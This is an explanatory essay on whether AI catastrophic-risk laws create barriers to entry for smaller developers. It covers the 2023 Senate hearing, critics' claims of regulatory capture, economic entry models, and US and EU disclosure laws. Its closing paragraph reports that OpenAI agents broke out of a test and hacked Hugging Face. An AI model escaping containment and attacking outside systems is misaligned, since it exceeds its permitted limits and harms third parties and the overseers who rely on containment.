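# Does AI Catastrophic-Risk Regulation Shut Out Smaller Developers? The Claim and the Evidence

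## The claim, its origins and the people who make it

Several heads of leading AI companies say publicly that future AI systems could kill large numbers of people or escape human control, and they ask governments for laws against those dangers. Critics say these laws will mainly protect the companies that ask for them. They argue that smaller developers lack the money and staff to comply as easily as large ones, so the companies now ahead will stay ahead. Defenders reply that the laws apply to only a few of the largest developers, and that those developers spend far more on chips and salaries than they will ever spend on compliance.

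Both sides use the same few terms. Catastrophic-risk advocacy is public argument that advanced AI could cause mass death, vast damage or loss of human control, and that law should guard against it. Company executives engage in it, as do academics and politicians with no company to protect. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that makes entering a market less worthwhile for a new competitor. Incumbents are the companies already in a market, and entrants are those trying to join it. Compliance cost is the money, staff time and delay involved in meeting a legal requirement. Part of it is usually a fixed cost, which stays about the same whatever the company's size and so takes up a larger share of revenue at a company that earns less. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to favour the interests of the companies being regulated.

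A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The number of FLOPs used to train a model measures the computing effort, and legislators can set a compute threshold, a total above which a law's duties apply. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and adapt. Open weights matter here because many small companies build on them instead of training their own models, and because developers can't monitor or withdraw copies of weights they have published. A law that requires such control would be harder on open-weight developers than on companies that keep their models on their own servers.

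### Motive, effect and size

The claim that safety laws shut out smaller developers combines three assertions. The first is about motive, and holds that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that give them. The second is that the rules would keep competitors out, and the third is that this effect is large enough to change who competes. People tend to argue for all three at once, but each needs its own evidence.

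A company's motive for seeking regulation does not determine whether the resulting law shuts out smaller developers. A chief executive might sincerely fear that her company's next model could help someone build a biological weapon, and ask for a licensing law. If getting a licence then takes a year and $50 million, a start-up with $40 million is out of the market. Another executive might believe none of this and talk about extinction only to hold off rivals. If the legislature then passes a law that exempts every small company and requires the rest to publish a safety plan, none of his competitors are excluded.

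Some critics make only part of the claim. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that prefers markets to regulation, grants that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and bases its case on the effects of regulation. It argues that when an industry and a public-interest movement want the same rules for different reasons, a pattern economists call "bootleggers and Baptists", the costs tend to fall hardest on small firms and entrants. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) is about motive and does not discuss barriers to entry. The article, written for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns over the present-day harms of automated systems, argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw lawmakers' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes. It links this to the later weakening of the European Union's AI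 Act.

Kayser-Bril's account is also hard to reconcile with the usual one. He says the companies use fear to escape regulation, which implies that they want weak laws, but they would need burdensome laws to exclude rivals. A company could conceivably want both, with weak rules for today's products and rules for future products that only it can meet. But showing that the warnings are self-interested is not enough to establish which laws a company wants. His evidence is mostly timing, plus the fact that executives who signed a call for a pause in March 2023 did not pause.

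### The 2023 hearing and the first replies

Much of the present argument goes back to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". According to the *Transcript* published by Hendrix (2023), Altman first proposed a new regulator that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke the safety standards. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can replicate itself and get out "into the wild". In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested the slightly milder "licensing or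 registration requirements". The difference matters for competition because a developer can register by telling the government what it is doing, but needs the government's consent to get a licence.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line would fall. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, with a threshold that could change as algorithms improve. He preferred to draw the line by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He wanted a different, lighter regime for models below the line, so as not to stop start-ups, individual researchers and the open-source community.

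The objection came up at the same hearing, when Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency. Altman said one was a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't", and that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, called the danger regulatory capture, in which "we just keep out the little players" because only the big ones can handle the burden. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, later warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger". Marcus still wanted a safety review before wide release, modelled on the US drug regulator's, and treated capture as a problem to avoid when designing the rules.

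Altman's exemption protects only start-ups that stay behind the frontier, and later critics have reason to object to that limit. A start-up that wants to match OpenAI's best model needs the same licence as OpenAI. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said he expected only a small number of companies to be able to build the most capable models. He saw "benefits and danger" in that, one benefit being that there are fewer companies to keep an eye on. He also said there must be enough of them to give consumers a choice. He plainly saw some advantage in a small field, but that does not prove he planned to exclude anyone.

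OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most advanced model, two months before the hearing, and had a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in the company. IBM's privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, doubted the need for a new agency and wanted rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. IBM sells to businesses and had no consumer chatbot of its own. The two companies' disagreement about licensing is evidence against treating "big tech" as a single lobby.

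The press then questioned Altman's motives. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described his request as "a smart maneuver" because a company that expects regulation is better off welcoming it and helping to shape it. This is a modest version of the assertion about motive, and it would apply to almost any company facing a new law.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, went much further in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay he published on 6 June 2023, three weeks after the hearing. According to Shin (2023), he was answering what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington. Andreessen (2023) dismissed "killer software" as out of the movies. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), he divided the advocates of regulation into naive believers and cynical operators, and predicted that the operators would get what they want,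 namely "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". He proposed letting big AI companies build as fast and aggressively as they can while denying them government protection from competitors (Andreessen, 2023). A venture capital firm makes its money by backing young companies, which a barrier to entry would hurt. It also gains from light regulation generally, whether or not a given rule favours incumbents.

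Two well-known researchers made similar claims that October. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were stirring up fear of human extinction, which lobbyists used to argue for laws that would damage open-source AI. By then, Ng ran an AI teaching company and a fund that builds AI start-ups. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, so strict rules on open weights would have restricted its own strategy.

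Meta, a very large company, has backed the claim about smaller developers from early on. The division the claim describes has often been between open and closed models as much as between large and small companies.

### The claim in autumn 2026

The argument returned with new force after 12 September 2026, when Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged the leading developers to slow down together and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, responded favourably. The timing invited suspicion because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was, by many accounts, winning the commercial race.

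Aidan Gomez, co-founder and chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, replied the next day. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said he does not downplay the risks, but he objected to who would write the rules. He argued that a few dominant companies were using fear to seek an exception from competition law and dictate terms to everyone else, which he called "a cartel by any other name". The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) brought the same objection to a wider audience two days later.

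Gomez's main precedent comes from finance. According to Gomez, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three credit-rating firms for use in its capital rules in 1975 and never published criteria for approving others. Twenty-five years later there were still three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. This is a good warning about official evaluators, but the barrier shut out rival raters, and companies could still issue bonds. The parallel in AI would be a closed group of safety assessors, which could make audits expensive or biased, but one would still have to show that this keeps new developers out.

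A cartel also differs from a costly rule. Companies in a cartel agree to hold back, and if only the leading AI companies did that, their rivals could catch up. The agreement becomes a threat to entrants when the law extends it to them, or when the leaders get to set the standard that everyone must meet. Gomez's complaint is mostly about the leaders setting the standard.

Cohere has a large commercial stake in the argument. It sells itself as a "sovereign" alternative for governments and companies that do not want to depend on American providers, so distrust of Silicon Valley helps its sales. In June, when the US government blocked Anthropic's latest models, Cohere reported "huge" interest from potential customers (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). Cohere is also not a tiny company. Fortune (2026) reported that its purchase of Germany's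 Aleph Alpha would create a company worth around $20 billion.

Joe Lonsdale co-founded the technology company Palantir, founded the venture capital firm 8VC, has backed defence companies such as Anduril, and owns a small stake in Anthropic. Brock (2026) reports in *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* that, at a conference in Austin on 25 September, Lonsdale criticised people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI for funding outside groups that campaign for stronger regulation. He called what the two companies were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of an "oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He also said that safety "is a real thing" and that he was proud of his investment. That he criticised a company he holds shares in is some evidence of sincerity, though weaker because his stake is small and his main business is funding other technology companies.

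The conservative columnist Erick Erickson gave perhaps the clearest statement of the mechanism in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). Amodei wants compulsory audits, Erickson noted, and audits are fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. Liability for harm grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more, but Amodei's essay did not mention it. Erickson quoted David Sacks, a venture investor and President Trump's former AI czar, who called the proposals a possible "bid for regulatory capture". Erickson also predicted that Anthropic would get through an approval process based on model size while start-ups would not, and he thought Meta was the competitor most at risk. The fixed-cost point is sound, but the prediction about start-ups holds only for those whose models are large enough to need approval.

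Critics on the left agree about who benefits but want nearly the opposite response. Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, believes that Amodei means what he says. But his *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because it would require every developer to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This benefit requires no cynical motive. Anthropic has already paid for most of its own compliance, while rivals, including OpenAI and Google as well as start-ups, would face extra costs. Karpf wants government to regulate harder and the companies to have less say in how. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) takes a similar position, calling Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation and urging readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and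 OpenAI.

None of these three commentators sells AI models, so they don't have the most obvious conflict of interest, but each had a settled view of regulation before this dispute began. Left and right also agree less than they appear to. Andreessen and Erickson cite capture as a reason for fewer rules, while Karpf and Noah cite it as a reason for rules that the industry did not draft. Amodei has meanwhile written a second essay, discussed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that sets out principles for legislation.

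### The case against the claim

In their best argument, defenders of the laws accept that the companies are self-interested and focus on questions of effect and size, so they do not need to show that Amodei or Altman is disinterested.

A compliance cost keeps a developer out of the market only if the developer has to pay it and it is large enough to change the decision to enter. Laws with a high compute threshold exempt nearly every start-up, since few companies train models on that scale. For those that do, the cost is unlikely to change the decision. Suppose a new developer needs $2 billion for chips and staff to reach the frontier, and a safety law adds $10 million, or 0.5 per cent. The law would deter this developer only if it expected a profit of less than $10 million, and few investors would back a $2 billion venture for so small a return.

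Hardware was already limiting who could compete before any such law existed. At a 2023 hearing, when no licence was required, Altman already expected few companies at the frontier, and Senator Alex Padilla remarked that the largest actors are the ones who can afford the data and computing power. Mills (2026), who is sympathetic to the critics, also observes in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that the price and scarcity of advanced chips filter out most start-ups before compliance becomes a factor. If OpenAI must pay for audits and a start-up below the threshold need not, the exemption even gives the start-up a slight advantage.

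This reply is strong for a disclosure law, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and test results and to report incidents. It is weaker for prior approval, where a developer may not release a model until a public authority permits it. The main burden of prior approval is delay, and high spending on chips does not reduce that burden to half a per cent. A company with a single product and no other income may run out of money during a six-month wait that a company with many products could survive. Counting only the developers a law covers can also understate its effect on small companies. If a law discouraged Meta from publishing its model weights, every small company that builds on them would be worse off, even if the law did not cover it.

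Much of the dispute therefore depends on facts that neither side can establish by pointing to the other's investors. Economists can use theory to work out when a fixed cost favours incumbents, but not how large that cost is. The texts of the laws show who has to comply, and with what. The most direct evidence of the cost's size comes from comparing estimates of compliance costs with what developers spend on chips and staff, provided the estimates include delay as well as lawyers' fees. Studies of earlier regulation, such as that of drugs or data privacy, can show that rules have driven small firms out of other markets, although hardly any of those markets cost billions to enter before they were regulated.

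The lobbying record is evidence about motive. The critics' account fits a company that campaigns for stricter rules on open weights rather well, but it is hard to reconcile with a company campaigning against a law that would have burdened its rivals more than itself. Lobbying does not show how many competitors a law has kept out. The most direct evidence of that is the number of new developers that have approached the frontier since the first laws took effect. A steady flow of them would be strong evidence against a large effect. A shortage would be harder to interpret, because expensive chips would also cause one and because companies that the rules deterred from starting do not appear in the figures.

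## What economic theory predicts

In economic theory, a compliance cost keeps a developer out of a market when it exceeds the profit the developer would otherwise expect to make there. The same law could therefore have a large effect on entry in one part of the AI market and little effect in another.

### When a fixed cost deters entry

Let K be what a developer must spend to enter a market, mostly on chips and staff, and let F be the fixed cost of complying with a safety law. Let π be the profit the developer expects from the venture before subtracting either cost. Without the law, it enters if π is greater than K. With the law, it enters if π is greater than K + F. The law therefore deters only developers for whom

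K < π ≤ K + F

A developer that expects less than K would have stayed out anyway, and one that expects more than K + F enters regardless.

Suppose compliance costs $1 million. If entry costs $100 million, the law deters only developers that expect to make between $100 million and $101 million, so a venture must make 1 per cent more than before to be worthwhile. If entry costs $2 million, the law deters those that expect to make between $2 million and $3 million, and a venture may have to make up to 50 per cent more.

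The number of developers deterred depends on how many have expectations in that range. If potential entrants' expected profits were spread evenly between zero and twice the cost of entry, half of these developers would enter without the law. The law would stop one in a hundred of those entrants in the $100 million market and half of them in the $2 million market. Real expectations won't be spread so evenly, and a law would deter more start-ups if many were close to breaking even. But each developer that stays out leaves more customers for the rest, which makes entry more attractive to the next one.

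Suppose complying with a regulation costs each company already selling AI $1 million a year. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue and 0.1 per cent for one with $1 billion. If both had profit margins of 15 per cent before the regulation, the small company's annual profit falls from $1.5 million to $500,000, while the large company's falls from $150 million to $149 million. The small company is much worse off but still has a reason to stay in business. With an initial margin of 8 per cent, it would instead lose $200,000 a year. The cost therefore burdens small companies more, but whether it shuts them out also depends on their profit margins.

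The timing of the cost also matters. A start-up with a one-in-twenty chance of success bears the full $1 million if it must comply before its first release. If the law applies only to companies that have already succeeded, the start-up's expected cost is one-twentieth of that, or $50,000. An exemption for small companies therefore helps even founders who hope to outgrow it. This protection depends on the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, discusses a law that would apply once a company's annual spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. That would exempt small companies regardless of the kind of model they built, but it could cover a well-funded newcomer before it had earned anything.

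The size of K depends on which part of the market a developer wants to enter. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable general-purpose models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. Training such a model costs a great deal, but serving one more user costs very little, so the average cost falls as use grows. Scarce talent, data and computing power add to the leaders' advantage. Among less capable models, Vipra and Korinek found a lively market with many open-source models, including a large number that researchers had adapted from Meta's Llama.

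Together with the entry condition, this weakens the critics' argument. A given compliance cost deters entry least at the frontier, where entry is already very expensive. It would deter entry most among smaller models, which laws with high compute thresholds don't cover.

Vipra and Korinek share some of the critics' worries. They warn that leading companies may lobby to keep others out, and that concentration may lead to more regulatory capture. They still want regulators to set safety and quality standards for the most advanced models, much as they do for public utilities, because a company with few competitors has less reason to provide quality. They also see a possible safety benefit in concentration, since racing competitors may release products too early and spend less on safety research. They were writing in September 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader, and new companies could still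 prove their forecast of natural monopoly wrong.

### Delay, liability and cautious investors

Compliance budgets usually leave out delay, the main burden of prior approval. A developer loses sales while it waits, and competitors may catch up. Delay therefore reduces operating profit (π), whereas an audit fee only adds to fixed costs (F).

Suppose the delay from a review costs a developer a fifth of its expected profit, π. It then enters only if 0.8π is greater than K + F. With an entry cost K of $100 million and an audit fee F of $1 million, π has to exceed $126.25 million, compared with $101 million if there were no delay. If the developer also spends $8 million a month on staff and idle chips during a three-month review, the figure rises to $156.25 million. The delay therefore raises the barrier to entry far more than the audit fee does. An incumbent also has to wait, but it can keep selling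 its previous model.

The cost of liability is harder to estimate. If a law lets people sue over a catastrophe, a developer must guess how likely a lawsuit is, what a court will consider reasonable care, and how large the damages could be. A one-in-200 chance of a $1 billion judgment has an expected cost of $5 million for a company that could pay it. A start-up with $20 million in assets can't lose more than $20 million, so its expected loss is $100,000. By this arithmetic, liability is a lighter burden on the small company. But the small company is again at a disadvantage if customers demand insurance or a promise to cover their losses, which a large company can offer from its own funds. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

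Investors may also demand a higher return when they cannot tell what rules a company will face. An investor who wants 25 per cent a year needs a $100 million stake to grow to about $305 million in five years. At 30 per cent, the stake must reach about $371 million. The extra $66 million could deter investment even in a company that is exempt today, because investors are paying for what the company may become. This effect is easy to exaggerate, since outsiders cannot count how many ventures investors turned down because of a law rather than for one of many other reasons. A clear law might even reassure investors if the alternative is several more years of argument about what the law will be.

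### Why an industry might ask for regulation

Companies usually resist new costs, but some industries seem to welcome regulation that imposes them. The best-known explanation is from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that a powerful industry prefers controls on entry to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new companies that claim a share. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, he wrote, and refiners favoured them because they would have had to share a subsidy with new refiners. He also noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Stigler's name is now associated with the idea of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point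 out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

Stigler's account applies only when the industry has votes and money to offer politicians, the government can close the market, and opponents are too scattered to resist. His own tests gave it mixed support. In the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits on lorries where farmers owned more of them and where railway journeys were longer, so that lorries competed less with trains, as one would expect if economic interests shaped the rules. His results on occupational licensing were weaker. More than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and he said the results were not robust.

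The leading AI companies have plenty of money, and a government could probably police a market that depends on huge data centres. But their opponents are also organised, and include venture capital firms, Meta and the many businesses that build on open-weight models. Stigler found that veterinary surgeons, whose customers included organised livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with more livestock.

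A law that exempts small companies does not control entry as directly as the aviation board did. Stigler's theory still allows for the exemption, because he thought small companies had more political influence than their share of output would suggest. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 per cent. An exemption might therefore be a concession to small companies that helps pass a law the large companies want. Stigler also expected regulators to slow the growth of new firms, which seems closer to what a compute threshold could do. If a threshold has that effect, developers should cluster just below it.

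*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) narrowed the question from a whole industry to one dominant company facing a fringe of small competitors. A company that cuts prices to drive out rivals loses money now in the hope of gains later. It can profit much sooner by raising its rivals' costs, because they then produce less, which lets it increase its price or market share even if none of them leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

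The strategy pays if the price at which the dominant company can sell its old output rises by more than its own average cost. In simplified form, the condition is

s × ΔMC > ΔAC

where ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), ΔAC is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, and s is the share of the rivals' increase that passes into the market price. That share is low when customers readily buy less as prices rise. If a rule adds $2 to the rivals' marginal cost and half of it passes into the price, the dominant company gains as long as the rule adds less than $1 per unit to its own costs.

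A fixed compliance cost does not easily meet this condition. An annual audit does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so a rival that stays in the market has no reason to cut its output. The dominant company gains only if the audit makes some rivals leave or never start, a possibility Salop and Scheffman allow for. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. The most cited theory of raising rivals' costs therefore supports the critics' fixed-cost argument less than its title suggests.

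Exempting small rivals makes the dominant company worse off, because it alone pays for compliance while their costs don't rise (ΔMC is zero). Salop and Scheffman's condition might still hold between two companies that both have to comply. If Anthropic already does the testing that its proposals would require of everyone, as Karpf complained, the rules could benefit Anthropic by raising another large developer's costs.

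Voters still have to accept such a law, and *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, an economist and then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explains why they might. Earlier, while reviewing proposed regulations for the government, Yandle was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. His title refers to laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegally while their legal competitors are shut. Yandle thought such alliances succeed best when the public is broadly concerned about an issue and the proposed solution moves money from one group to another. It also helps if regulators find the law easy to administer.

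AI safety meets the condition of public concern, and the R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, but the bootleggers are harder to identify. The Sunday laws closed the bootleggers' competitors while the bootleggers kept selling. A safety law that exempts small developers does the opposite, because large AI companies have to comply and their smaller competitors don't. The large companies might still want the law, perhaps to reassure customers or to head off something stricter, but they would not be gaining at the small developers' expense.

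Yandle gives a reason to worry about how long exemptions will last. He observed that regulators like simple rules that apply to everyone, since these are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. He also thought that rules are hard to repeal once organised groups have fought for them. A compute threshold that stays fixed while computing gets cheaper would gradually cover more developers, and incumbents would have little reason to ask for a higher one. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". The theory can help identify who might support a law, but it gives no estimate of how many competitors the law would exclude.

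In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Thomas Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulation "to unjustly enrich themselves". He describes the injustices that captured safety rules could create, criticises several proposed remedies, and concludes by urging caution about a kind of regulation that, as he acknowledges, researchers, politicians and the public support. An argument that capture is likely is useful to someone drafting a law, but it doesn't establish that any particular law will keep small developers out.

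Capture can also leave an industry with too little regulation. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) were mainly concerned that company influence would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* counted 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. Evidence that companies influence policy is therefore consistent with either higher or lower barriers to entry.

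### Theoretical models of AI markets

Several researchers have built mathematical models of AI markets in which safety rules bind only some companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) concludes that safety pressure can make it easier for new companies to enter the market if incumbents face more of it.

One economic model describes a market with one incumbent and one entrant, each training a simple statistical predictor on its own data. Some of the data trains the predictor to perform well and the rest trains it to be safe. These goals partly conflict, as when a chatbot becomes less helpful because it refuses dangerous requests. Each company maximises performance while staying safe enough to avoid damage to its reputation. The incumbent has to meet a stricter safety limit, because the public watches it more closely and because some regulation applies only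 to developers that use a lot of computing power. All users choose the company with the better performance, so the question is how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent.

In the simplest case the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit at all. One might expect the entrant to have no chance, but it needs only a finite amount of data, which grows in proportion to

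(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

L is how unsafe a model would be if its developer cared only about performance, τ is how unsafe the incumbent's model is allowed to be, and ν measures how quickly performance improves with more data. If the limit is strict, τ is well below L, and the incumbent has to give up performance that more data cannot restore, which the entrant can exploit. As the limit loosens, τ approaches L and the entrant needs more and more data. With ν at 0.34, a value taken from research on language models, halving the difference in the brackets multiplies the data needed by roughly 59.

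The advantage also appears when the incumbent has limited data, as long as it has enough. When the incumbent has little data, the entrant needs about as much. In a middle range, the entrant's requirement grows with the incumbent's data raised to the power of 0.75, so if the incumbent's data grows 16-fold, the entrant's requirement grows only about eightfold. Beyond that range, the requirement stops growing.

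The result most relevant to legislators is that an entrant with its own safety limit can still enter with finite data as long as that limit is looser than the incumbent's. As the two limits converge, each halving of the remaining gap in achievable performance multiplies the data the entrant needs, at first by about eight and later by about 15 or more. A uniform standard would eliminate the entrant's advantage of a looser limit. Under these assumptions, critics who fear for small developers should prefer an exemption for them to a uniform rule.

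Easier entry reduces safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of "a race to the bottom for safety", because the entrant wins customers by being less careful than the incumbent. This is a serious objection for catastrophic risks, since a dangerous model from a small company could do as much damage as one from a large one.

The analysis also leaves out much of what the critics have in mind, including audit fees, legal costs and delays, so F does not appear in it. It applies best to rules that change how a model behaves, because publishing a safety plan does not in itself make a model less helpful. Where safety and performance don't conflict, the entrant's advantage disappears. The analysis also leaves open whether an entrant would survive in the long run, and it omits businesses that build services on someone else's model.

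Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, call the lighter limits for newer companies "unrealistic in practice" and object to the reliance on simple linear regression. The objection to lighter limits is weak, since laws with compute thresholds do set lighter requirements for smaller developers. In their own model, a regulator bans any AI system below a certain level of safety, and every developer pays the same price to comply. A developer takes part only if it expects to gain more than that price, which is the entry condition without K.

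Bornstein and colleagues then add a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The regulator matches the approved systems in random pairs and rewards the safer one in each pair. In their experiments, participation was 15 per cent higher than under a plain minimum standard, because the chance of a reward offset part of the compliance cost. A regulator could use such rewards to reduce a barrier to entry. But large companies would probably collect most of them, because the developers that gain the most from releasing a system can justify spending the most on its safety.

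Small companies often adapt a larger company's AI model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when safety requirements apply to only one of the two companies. In the paper's economic model, a general-purpose developer first invests in safety, and then a specialist adapts the technology and may make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each unit of safety costs more than the one before. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose developer, the specialist or both.

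A simple example using the safety-only version of the model shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose the two companies split revenue equally, revenue is twice the level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1.0 and each company makes a profit of 0.75. If the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver at least 0.9, the general developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.9 anyway and still makes a small profit by doing so. Safety then falls to 0.9, the general developer's profit rises to 0.90, and the specialist's drops to 0.09.

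Rules for both companies can avoid this. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.6 and the specialist must bring the product to 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns 0.84, more than either earned without regulation. Each company wanted the other to invest more, and the law lets both rely on that investment. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs across a wide range of settings, provided that, without the rule, the general developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit.

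The model's general developer has no competitors, so the model cannot predict how many new developers would enter at the frontier. The gain for both companies also depends on customers paying for safety. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers, so companies would earn less from preventing one than the model assumes. Even so, the result about specialists suggests that regulating only the uses of AI, as IBM's Christina Montgomery proposed at the 2023 Senate hearing, may not protect small companies. Weak duties on the companies that adapt AI could transfer much of their profit to the large developers that supply them.

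## Which developers the disclosure laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. All three laws target companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and they impose their heaviest duties only on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Very few start-ups come near either figure. The European Union's AI Act has a main compute threshold ten times lower and no revenue test, so a start-up with no revenue can have the same duties as Google.

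| Law | Compute threshold | Money test | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP | Training run costing over $100m | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, safeguards, yearly audit | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500m revenue for the full duties | All: release report, incident reports. Large: published safety framework, quarterly risk summaries | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
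| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | $500m revenue for the full duties | As in California, plus registration for large developers | $1m, then $3m | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | $500m revenue for the full duties | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | $1m, then $3m | Signed July 2026, in force from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
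| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for the full duties, about 10^23 for the basic ones | None | Basic: documentation, copyright policy. Full: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

### From SB 1047 to the present laws

SB 1047 was stricter than the American laws that followed it. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, if that computation cost over $100 million at market prices. The developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training began and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, take reasonable care to prevent that, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. If a violation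 caused death or serious damage, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, or $10 million for a $100 million training run, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

The bill had no revenue test, so a start-up that spent $100 million of its investors' money on one training run would have had the same duties as Google. The critics' concern was therefore reasonable for newcomers attempting training runs that expensive, but not for small companies in general.

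Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, he thought it too broad and not properly based on risk. But in his veto message he also faulted the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this focus "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Acting on this objection would bring more small developers under the law.

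Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The law divides companies into two tiers, which Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes in detail. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. When it releases such a model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must not retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic risk.

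A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, review the framework every year, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally every three months. The developer chooses which tests to use, but it must follow its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. A smaller company above the compute threshold therefore has duties under SB 53 but doesn't face that penalty for neglecting them.

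The duties are narrow even for the largest companies. This year OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

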